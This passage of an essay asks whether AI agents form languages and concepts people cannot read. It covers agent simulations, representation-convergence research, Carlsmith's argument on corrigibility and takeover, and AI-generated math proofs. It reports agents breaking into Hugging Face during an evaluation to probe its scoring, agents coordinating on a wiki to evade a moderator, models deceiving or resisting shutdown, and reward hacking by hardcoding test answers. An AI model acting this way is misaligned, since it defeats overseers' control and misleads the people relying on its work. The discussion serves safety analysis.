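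Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang at King's College London, compared the transcripts to James Joyce's fiction and to professional jargon, which makes sense within a group and shuts out everyone else. The comparison to jargon suggests an experiment that would make the percentages much easier to interpret. A hospital doctor might write "NPO, r/o PE, chase CT", meaning that the patient mustn't eat or drink, may have a blood clot in the lung and is waiting for a scan result. Most people couldn't follow this note, but they wouldn't consider it alien.

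Researchers could give the same automated judge, with the same instructions, the internal messages of a hospital ward or a trading floor. If it marked 35% of those messages as incomprehensible, the agents' dialects would look like ordinary workplace language, but if it marked only 5%, the agents' language would have become much harder for outsiders to understand in 16 days than an established human workplace's had in years. Giving the judge a short glossary would also help, because jargon should become readable once a reader knows about thirty terms, whereas a code with changing meanings would stay difficult.

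Outsiders can't yet do the second half of this comparison. SmarterArticles notes that Emergence has published its configuration files and replays of the worlds, but not yet the full transcripts that the language findings depend on, and that the accompanying papers haven't been peer reviewed. The Insider says the researchers caution that shared jargon isn't evidence of intent to hide anything.

### Strange words and familiar stories

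The agents' aims look much less strange than their vocabulary. In the earlier run, Emergence gave agents the same roles and starting conditions in five worlds and changed only the models. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes in 15 days. Those in the Claude world committed none and voted for proposals 98% of the time. An agent called Mira cast the decisive vote for her own removal. She wrote in her diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence", which could be a line from a science-fiction film.

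Some of this familiarity came from the design. The researchers built a world in which agents needed energy to survive and could hug, punch, intimidate, steal, vote and commit arson. An experiment like this can show that models readily behave in human ways when given the means, but not what they would pursue in an environment based less on human society.

TerraLingua, a project from the technology company Cognizant, produced similar stories. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a review of experiments with groups of AI agents, describes it as a persistent world in which agents have limited resources and lifespans, while an "AI Anthropologist" observes and interprets their society. Cognizant (2026) reports that within a week one line of agents had made poetry its defining tradition and adopted the motto "ALL ARE POETS". Another culture, built around breeding quotas, provoked manifestos against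 breeding. Some agents concluded that they were living inside an experiment.

This is a company's account of its own project and presumably features the most colourful episodes. Still, nearly all of them have obvious human precedents. Without human readers, the agents wrote at length about concerns they had learnt from people. Scripture, literary schools, population policy and the suspicion that the world is a simulation all appear many times in the text these models learnt from.

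### What spread on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in 2026, seemed to offer a much larger test. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes a site with more than 170,000 registered agents, discussion threads, reputation scores and many sub-communities. Agents founded a religion there, and the word for its followers, "crustafarian", spread to more than 80 sub-communities.

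The word spread less widely than these numbers first suggest. By the paper's count, about 520 agents used it, which is around 0.3% of those registered and six or seven for each sub-community it reached. The word is a pun on "crustacean" and "Rastafarian", and it works only for readers who know both.

Agents on Moltbook had human owners, who could tell them what to post. *Conversable Complexity* describes the site's main archive as a record of agent accounts, and readers can't tell from an account who thought of a particular post. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate which accounts were acting independently. Agents typically checked in at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person was intervening. Li found that none of the viral episodes had clearly begun with an autonomous agent. People had apparently supplied at least some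 of the material that others presented as evidence of machine culture.

*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment* raises a different doubt, which would apply even if no person had interfered. When people use a word together over months, each conversation changes what they remember about it, and later uses build on those memories. "Cloud" came to mean remote computing in this way, and people then built phrases such as "cloud storage" on that meaning. The paper calls this process entrenchment and uses weekly samples from eight Reddit communities as a human comparison.

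Agents on Moltbook can read earlier messages in a conversation, but nothing on the site changes the underlying model, and the community has no lasting shared memory of what its words mean. An agent that sees "crustafarian" in March interprets it with the same weights as one that saw it in February. A new word can therefore persist because agents keep seeing and repeating it, without its meaning developing as it would among people.

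This suggests that taking people out of a conversation isn't enough to produce a new language. The negotiating agents of 2017 learnt from each exchange through training. The *GlossoGen* agents could settle on a code between rounds, and Emergence's agents had diaries. Moltbook had far more agents than any of these, but they had much less ability to retain changes in their language and build on them. That could change if developers trained later models on Moltbook posts, as they have inadvertently trained models on conversations with Sydney.

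### Messages between agents in a real attack

Little is at stake in simulated worlds and social networks. In July 2026, however, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. If agents naturally developed a private language when working together, this would have been a good opportunity for them to do so.

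The investigators could still follow much of what the agents wrote. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked, which would have been very difficult if the agents' text had been opaque. *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026), a CNN report, says METR also examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' private reasoning, which were key to the investigation. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, worries that future investigators might look at the transcripts and find only numbers.

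The Insider describes another case in which OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language website, to share ways to get round restrictions and hide what they had done. Researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to them. When a moderator began deleting pages, the agents made backups and told one another where to continue the conversation. OpenAI disputed the description of this activity as attempted hacking and said it hadn't received the research before publication. The agents were writing for each other while evading a human moderator, but the researchers could still read their messages about where to go next.

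## Do more capable systems form human-like concepts?

Investigators could read the attacking agents' messages because the models had learnt human languages. A system that had never learnt one might use symbols of its own. If these stood for things we also distinguish, such as rivers, debts or danger, people could probably decipher many of them by matching each symbol to the situations in which the system used it. That would be much harder if a symbol grouped together things that no person would think of as alike. So if any good model of the world has to use roughly our concepts, outputs should stay translatable even without human examples or readers.

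### Why different minds might find the same concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls one version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, summarise almost everything about it that makes a difference on the other side of the room. Wentworth conjectures that most things have short summaries like this, that many everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that very different minds would find the same ones. davidad's view that leading models have grasped a natural concept of the good applies similar reasoning to ethics.

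The hypothesis is more convincing for some concepts than for others. A chair is something a creature with hips and knees can sit on, so a system without a body might have no reason of its own to group armchairs with bar stools. It would need the concept to predict what people will do when they enter a room, but not if it no longer had to deal with people.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) similarly proposed, and tested, that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs with similar lists are ones the network treats as similar. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall.

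The tenth number in one network's list needn't correspond to the tenth in another's, so Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network represents as similar. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the closest representations. They did the same for its caption, then counted how many of the ten pictures had their own captions among the ten captions. If three did, the original picture and caption scored 0.3.

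Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks also had representations more similar to each other. But the highest similarity between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, which means they shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

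They also offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. Under certain assumptions, the similarity such a network assigns to observations a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

where P(a) is how often a occurs and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. Suppose thunder occurs in 1% of ten-minute periods, but in 50% of those with lightning. The ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. If every event produced exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, pictures and sentences would occur together just as often as the events did. A network trained on either would then arrive at 3.9.

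Real pictures and sentences don't always contain the same information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also expect less convergence among specialised systems, which can rely on shortcuts that work for only one task.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares human colour perception with two arrangements of colours, one based on how often colours occur together in images and the other on how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements roughly match human perception. This is encouraging, but the match may partly come from the data, because people wrote the text and digital images record red, green and blue to suit human eyes.

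### What later tests left standing

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some common measures of similarity rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the larger pair is more likely to get a high score by chance. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only agreement clearly above the level they got from shuffled pairs.

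After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared. On one measure of overall structure, the correlation between a model's language ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. More capable models therefore seem more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

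Even this agreement may be quite crude. The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures are the closest 1%, which might include anything vaguely related. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures and captions to choose from.

| Pictures and captions to choose from | Shared among the ten nearest | Shared by chance | Same single nearest neighbour |
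|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.35 | 0.1 | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.08 | 0.000007 | 0.1% |

In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car at the same angle, while a language model might match the photograph's caption to one about the same make of car. Both matches are sensible. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared about four to six of their ten nearest neighbours in the larger collections, so the size of the collection doesn't explain the whole drop in agreement between vision and language models. Longer captions improved that agreement only up to about 100–250 words.

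The overlap is still thousands of times greater than chance, and it stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of each collection instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

AI outputs may stay recognisable to us if AI shares only our broad categories. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) suggests that people find a vision model's features easier to understand when the model groups things into the same broad categories as they do, and that matching human perception of fine visual detail matters less. If so, we might be able to tell that an unfamiliar message was about cars, and perhaps what it was for, even if we missed much of the detail.

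Similarity between models can also come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.864 between untrained language models, compared with 0.612 after training. Gröger and colleagues found that this type of score can be inflated, so the drop may not mean that training makes models less similar, but the result shows that two models can score highly without having discovered the same facts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against a related mistake, treating a spurious correlation as a real representation. For example, two networks might both group boats together only because photographs of boats usually contain water.

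### Do better models become more like people?

All these comparisons are between AI systems. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if human brains have developed the same representation of reality, better models should also match brains more closely. For several years, vision models did match brains more closely as they improved.

Neuroscientists test whether AI systems form human-like concepts by recording neurons in a part of a monkey's brain that helps it recognise objects, then trying to predict the neurons' responses from a neural network's internal numbers. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared these predictions with the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs. The predictions improved until accuracy reached about 70%, when the best network explained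 roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well. In a second set of recordings, a 2023 network that outperformed people on ImageNet modelled the monkey's brain no better than a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues think the newer networks use different visual clues from people. They asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object, then worked out which parts mattered most to each network. The closest network accounted for about half the variation in people's choices, and agreement fell steeply among more accurate networks. Some relied on watermarks or backgrounds. For example, a network might recognise a boat partly from the harbour behind it.

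This supports the claim that AI's methods will diverge from ours once systems surpass us. But the network's output is still "boat". Linsley and colleagues also reversed the trend by training networks to use the parts of the picture that people had highlighted, which improved the match with the monkey's neurons as well. At this level of accuracy, better performance alone didn't produce human-like vision, but human examples helped to restore it.

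Other visual tests give mixed results. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models of one common design matched human perception less well. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) tested 25 image-generating models and found that larger ones generally matched human judgements of what looks unnatural more closely. Among models that only analyse images, larger ones weren't reliably closer to human judgements.

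### Knowing more than the reader

Language models can also become less human-like by predicting words better than people do. People usually read a word more slowly when they don't expect it. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is for a model with surprisal, −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gave that word. Suppose a news story names an obscure minister. A small model that gave the name a 10% chance has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, while a large model that gave it 90% has a surprisal of 0.15 bits. If most readers pause at the name, the small model predicts their behaviour better.

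Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families and found that, within each family, larger models predicted human reading times less well. The study used reading times from 181 people who read stories and eye-tracking data from ten people who read newspaper editorials. The larger models particularly underestimated how long people spent on names, probably because these models had memorised more of their training text than any person could read. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, reports that most models fitted human reading best after about two billion tokens of training, which is very little by current standards.

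Later work largely supports this. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the models that best predict reading time behave much like simple counts of short word sequences. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) finds that larger models' surprisal is also worse at predicting brain scans. But human-like expectations may still exist inside large models. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that the numbers in a model's early layers are better than its surprisal at predicting how long people look at a word on first reading.

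None of this makes the larger models' output harder to read. A historian who isn't surprised by the minister's name also reads differently from most of us, but we can still follow what she writes.

### Training that makes models less like us

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison with human behaviour in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses, and measured how much probability models gave to what each person actually did. In one experiment, people had to say whether words such as "bunkpunk" and "bloodshed" existed in English. One participant rejected "seaplane", which is a real word. A model that predicts people well has to give some probability to this mistake, even though a good assistant should know the word.

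Models that had only been pretrained predicted people better than almost all the instruction-following and reasoning models built from them. On average, the instruction-following models did 0.11 standard deviations worse and the reasoning models 0.14 worse. These gaps are small, but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the pretrained models became better at predicting people with each generation.

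Binz and colleagues found that after the later training, models' single best guesses matched people's responses less often, so overconfidence alone can't explain the poorer match. The match worsened most in experiments on language and reasoning, perhaps because training for correct answers removes human biases that the models had learnt from text.

These results complicate the claim's first premise. Assistants' later training usually includes human feedback, yet the models that predict people best have learnt only from human examples. Raters reward helpful and correct answers, but people's own answers are often neither. Later training can make a model more human-like if it rewards human-like responses. When researchers trained a model called Centaur on people's responses in some of the experiments, its predictions of people's responses in new experiments improved by 0.28 standard deviations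 on average.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a similar shift in prose, with later training moving a model's writing from ordinary human text towards a polished assistant style. Many readers can now recognise this style as a machine's, but they have no trouble understanding it.

*CogGym* (2026), another large comparison with human experiments, found that larger and newer models matched people better. Among models with public weights, the correlation between size and fit to human responses was 0.81 on experiments presented as text. Models matched people less well on physical reasoning than on other subjects. The finding about size is compatible with Binz and colleagues' result, because they compared each assistant with the pretrained model it came from. A large assistant could predict people better than a small one and still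 do worse than its own pretrained version.

### Patterns that people can't see

The differences so far are in how well models predict people or which familiar clues they use. Adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err, suggest that models can also use patterns for which we have no concept. For instance, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog might make a network label it "cat" while a person sees no change.

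In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that these patterns can be useful information. They use the term "non-robust features" for patterns in the data that help to predict the right answer but are easy to disrupt and incomprehensible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises two experiments that support this. In one, networks trained only on adversarial images that all looked mislabelled to people, such as dogs marked "cat". The networks then classified ordinary photographs well, and could recognise real cats. In the other, removing the non-robust features from the training images made networks harder to fool but less accurate.

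This is good evidence that a model can have a useful category with no human counterpart. It also shows why AI systems could share categories that humans lack. An altered image that fools one network often fools another, apparently because both have learnt the same pattern, which is invisible to humans. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that two systems could independently learn the same distinction even if no human description of it were adequate. Such systems might be able to communicate using distinctions that we couldn't interpret.

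Not all adversarial examples work this way, though. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use real patterns in the data from those that exploit a weakness in a particular network. People aren't always baffled by them either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer had given an adversarial image, and did better than chance on most of the images.

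### The part of a model that can be put into words

Language models must have at least some concepts they can express to us. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to find these concepts inside Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026).

Their method measures which words a small change to the model's internal numbers makes it more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to find the internal pattern associated with each word in the model's vocabulary. They could then describe the model's state at any moment with a short list of words. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared on the list. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven"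 in later ones. None of these words were in the copied sentence.

The patterns also affect the model's output. In one test, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. It would have answered "soccer", but when they swapped the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "rugby". When they suppressed all these word-like patterns, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning. These results make it plausible that people could follow some of a model's reasoning even if it stopped writing a chain of thought.

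The patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. Even for a single nameable concept, about 93% of the internal representation typically lay outside the patterns. But the small part within them had most of the influence on what the model said. When the researchers swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

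The other 93% of the variation is largely unexplained. It may account for more or less than 93% of the model's thinking, since variation measures how much the numbers change, not how important they are. Some of it may be routine processing like our own. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage with an adjective although the word "adjective" didn't appear in its internal list, much as English speakers say "big red ball" without thinking of a rule about word order. But some of it could be concepts that we lack. The method can't find those because it looks only for patterns associated with words, and in its basic form only single-token words.

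Claude also learnt from human text and has to answer in human languages, so it's unsurprising that its reasoning uses human words. A system that never talked to people might have similar patterns tied to its own symbols, but these would help us only if we could translate the symbols.

### The missing test

Most of the models in these studies learnt from human data. People wrote the text, chose what to photograph and decided which categories ImageNet should contain. Two models trained on such data may agree because they've learnt the structure of the world or the same human habits. The results on disagreement show that models can move away from people despite learning from human data, but not how far they would go without it. The human chess concepts in AlphaZero are a partial exception, since it didn't learn from human games but still played a game that people invented.

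Astronomy comes closer to the test we need because galaxies aren't arranged to suit human categories. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) uses images of the same objects from two sky surveys with different filters and resolutions. It cites earlier work in which larger models were more likely to represent the same objects as similar. The paper also distinguishes between representations becoming more alike and becoming easier to translate into each other. Translation would be enough for an astronomer who wanted to understand what a model had found. But these tests only compare models with each other, so someone would still have to check whether the groupings the models have in common mean anything to an astronomer.

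If Ineffable Intelligence succeeds in training capable agents without human data, researchers could run a much better test by looking for human concepts inside those agents, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero, and checking whether people could learn the agents' other concepts.

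## Would unrecognisable outputs be dangerous?

Having internal concepts that no person could learn wouldn't by itself make such agents dangerous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Much of the essay is a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Carlsmith wrote it shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, but was speaking only for himself.

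### From strange drives to catastrophe

Carlsmith reconstructs their argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. AIs built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What these AIs want most will be a world that is almost worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind will be able to take over the world and reshape it to suit those drives.
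4. So if we build superintelligence with such methods, it will take over and leave a world that is almost worthless to us.

Carlsmith uses "human-like motivations" to mean motivations built from human concepts, whether or not any person has them. An AI that wanted only paperclips, in the ordinary sense of the word, would have human-like motivations, although no human would choose that aim.

He isn't sure the first premise is true. When current models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons we can follow, such as finishing a task or staying helpful. He also thinks anyone who took the Sydney episode as a sign that alignment is hard should take the scarcity of similar episodes as a sign that it's easier. Still, the stranger reasoning transcripts that OpenAI and Apollo published give him the impression of an alien mind. He finds it plausible that more powerful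 models will stay strange, so he asks what would follow if they did.

His main objection is that strange motives guarantee strange behaviour only in some situations, while the conclusion depends on strange behaviour in situations where an AI could do great harm. Even there, the behaviour would have to go wrong in a specific way. An AI that answered a dangerous request with a page of irrelevant poetry would have failed, but it wouldn't have tried to seize power.

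Carlsmith suggests that picking out the actions that fit an instruction may be similar to classifying images. Adversarial examples show that image classifiers don't identify cats quite as we do, yet a well-trained one can still recognise cats in photographs unlike those it was trained on. He accepts that reliability has to be far higher when a mistake could destroy the world.

He makes the same point using honesty as an example. One imagined AI cares about honesty, and another cares about "schmonesty", an invented concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some cases. Schmonesty might permit false statements about the weather on other planets, for example. The second AI has an alien motive, but it's as safe as the first unless the two concepts differ in a case where lying would help it gain power. People's ideas of honesty also differ a little, and we can still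 trust more than one person.

How reassuring this is depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose schmonesty differs from honesty in one decision in 1,000, and one in 100 of those differences would let the AI do something dangerous. An AI that made 50 decisions a day would reach such a case about once every five and a half years. A company running enough copies to make a million decisions a day would reach about ten a day. Carlsmith expects that most copies would still be following instructions and could help deal with the rest. That seems reasonable if copies fail at different times, but much less so if one situation can make every copy fail at once.

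### Following instructions or running the world

Carlsmith sees an older argument behind the one about alien drives, namely that an AI's values must be exactly right because extreme optimisation turns a small error into a worthless world. He accepts this for a "sovereign", Yudkowsky's term for an AI that people would trust with unlimited power, but he doesn't think developers should be trying to build one. By the usual arguments, even a sovereign with perfect values would take control away from people, because it could do more good that way. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power, which is close to what researchers call corrigibility.

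Turning down such opportunities works more like a rule than a goal. Someone with a strict rule against lying won't tell one lie today to avoid telling five tomorrow, because the rule applies to what they are about to do. An AI with a rule to obey instructions would likewise accept shutdown, even though it would then follow fewer of them.

Carlsmith suspects that rules like this tolerate small errors better than goals do. Recognising a cat in an unusual photograph is easier than producing the most cat-like image possible, because a search for the maximum tends to find images that are wrongly rated as highly cat-like. Gao and colleagues' proxy judge had the same problem with the sponge riddle.

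The weak point is that an instruction-following AI also has to plan. If a company tells it to make money over the next ten years without breaking the law, it will search for profitable plans and use the rule against breaking the law to reject some. Suppose the rule catches 99% of harmful plans. If the AI considers one harmful plan, that plan has a 1% chance of getting through. If it considers 200, and the rule's mistakes are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through.

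Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, and Carlsmith counts it as one of the two biggest obstacles to corrigibility, along with giving a rule the right weight. An AI that puts too little weight on avoiding lies will lie when the stakes are high, but too much weight may make it too cautious to be useful. But both problems would also arise in an AI with thoroughly human motives. Carlsmith thinks nobody has yet shown that a slightly wrong rule that produced good behaviour in training will probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power later.

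### Why powerful systems might be different

In a good reply that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's AIs may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligent AI would meet them constantly because it would be more intelligent and have more options. A cat classifier's record would be less reassuring if every new photograph were very different from the ones it was trained on. An error that has no effect in a chatbot could also matter a great deal in a system that plans years ahead. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown, since both would help it achieve the goal.

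Carlsmith grants that companies will want some AIs to pursue results over years. But an AI that wants power only a little may still decide not to seek it. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 10 units and a failed attempt at −50. Trying benefits it on average only if its chance of success is above 83%. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that takeover will be so easy that any interest in it is enough to make an AI try. His argument is therefore strongest for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes can help with later safety research, and weakest for superintelligence.

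He also thinks developers could make the new situations more like earlier ones. They could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, and test it thoroughly before giving it any. That would take time and discipline, and developers can be wrong about which settings are safe, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

One commenter on the essay adds that AIs' good behaviour so far is poor evidence of safety, because an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well until it could escape control. Another argues that AIs may be only weakly committed to rules. People follow rules partly because they like to think of themselves as decent, whereas developers mostly train AIs to get results, so an AI might treat a rule, or an order to stop, as an obstacle to plan around. A third points out that one developer building an obedient AI doesn't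 prevent another from building an ambitious one.

Yudkowsky has long doubted that AIs would absorb rules. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks him why AIs wouldn't take in ethical prohibitions as most children do. Yudkowsky answers that everything Alexander named would go wrong at once, along with several other things, and that getting even three of them right wouldn't save us. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay that expects AI to move to a more brain-like design, is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky but argues that many of the reasons for optimism about current language models apply less and less.

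Carlsmith would agree with some of this. He says that relying on strange drives to keep smarter-than-human AIs from seizing power is extremely dangerous, and he wants earlier AIs to help people find an alternative. But he objects that strangeness alone doesn't lead to catastrophe. Someone who expects harm has to explain how it would happen, and the explanation differs for unrecognisable forms, methods and aims.

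### When people can't check the work

Unreadable text does no damage by itself. A pharmacist who can't read a prescription may hand over the wrong drug if she guesses, but not if she phones the doctor. Unrecognisable output becomes dangerous when it also contains a mistake or something malicious and someone relies on it anyway. People lose one chance to catch the problem, so the danger depends on whether they have another, and in mathematics they have a very good one.

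On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Some of OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics papers are very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the papers as AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic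 University of Chile was kinder about those he had looked at, and thought they gave better credit to other authors.

About 42% of the main results come with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Polu, Han and Sutskever, writing about earlier work on automated proof at OpenAI, compare the proof a formal system finally accepts to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. Hardly anyone reads the proof in this form, and nobody has to, because a fairly small program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true needs to read only its statement and the definitions it uses, which might fill a page even when the proof fills thousands.

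That page still needs careful reading. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that involves subtraction may therefore state something its author didn't mean, and Lean will still accept a correct proof of it.

The formal proof can also differ from the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof is sound, but it doesn't establish that the argument people are trying to read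 is correct.

How far anyone should trust a result therefore depends on both the formal proof and the paper.

| | Experts can follow the paper | Experts can't follow the paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Lean proof of the right statement** | Safe to accept, and others can learn from it | Safe to accept, but hard to build on |
| **No Lean proof** | Experts can check it, given time | Nobody has good grounds to rely on it |

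OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had acknowledged the problem with the bottom row, describing the correctness of proofs like these as "hard to establish without expert review". Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from the October release within a day, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, bringing the total to about 2.4% of the manuscripts, counting only faults found almost immediately.

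Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. If 95% of those are right and a mathematician builds on five chosen at random, the chance that all five are sound is only 77%. Some fields may have much less formal checking than the average suggests. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Only seven seemed significant to him, and only one had formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

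A proof isn't necessarily dangerous just because nobody can follow it, but formal checking doesn't make it harmless either. A verified method for quickly breaking common encryption would be correct and very dangerous. Lean also can't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

This reassurance doesn't extend far beyond mathematics. No program can confirm that a contract is fair or that a hospital's new staffing plan is safe, because nobody can write down exactly what it should check. In those fields, people who can't read the work have to trust the person or AI that produced it.

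### Plans with effects nobody foresaw

An unfamiliar method can do harm even when the text is clear and we share the aim. AlphaZero's bishop detour surprised a grandmaster but couldn't hurt anyone, because a chess move affects nothing outside the board. Most work does affect other things. Suppose an AI runs a reservoir to prevent floods and generate electricity. It finds that releasing water in short bursts at night does both better than any schedule engineers have tried. Anyone can read the AI's schedule. But nobody told the AI about the salmon in the river, and the bursts wash away the gravel where they lay their eggs.

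An engineer could easily miss this, because her checks come from experience with ordinary schedules. Suppose 2% of schedules have a serious fault, whether they are ordinary or unfamiliar, and her checks catch 95% of the faults in ordinary schedules but 50% of those in unfamiliar ones. She would miss a fault in one in 1,000 ordinary schedules and one in 100 unfamiliar ones, even though the unfamiliar schedules are no worse. An explanation of why the bursts work might lead her to think about the riverbed, so an AI that couldn't explain itself would make the problem worse.

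So far, there is little sign that the most advanced systems rely on methods this foreign to experts. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes a result by OpenAI's Astra on soficity, a property of groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The article attributes Astra's success to patience in combining existing ideas.

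### Harm in plain English

An AI system with a bad goal can do harm even if its writing and methods are familiar. For example, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure, is often easy to understand.

Suppose a company asks a model for a program that calculates delivery charges, and rewards it if 20 tests pass. The model could write 20 lines, one for each test, such as "if the parcel weighs 3 kilos and is going to Leeds, charge £7.40". A trainee programmer could read these lines and see what was wrong with them. But the tests pass, and if nobody reads the code, customers whose parcels don't match any of the tests will be charged the wrong price.

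The medical answers that exploited an incomplete rubric were also in ordinary English. Flattery is too, and its fluency makes it more harmful, since a user would stop reading gibberish. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks failures of this kind have probably contributed to cases of psychosis among users. That is only a commenter's opinion, but if it's right, readable text has already done serious harm.

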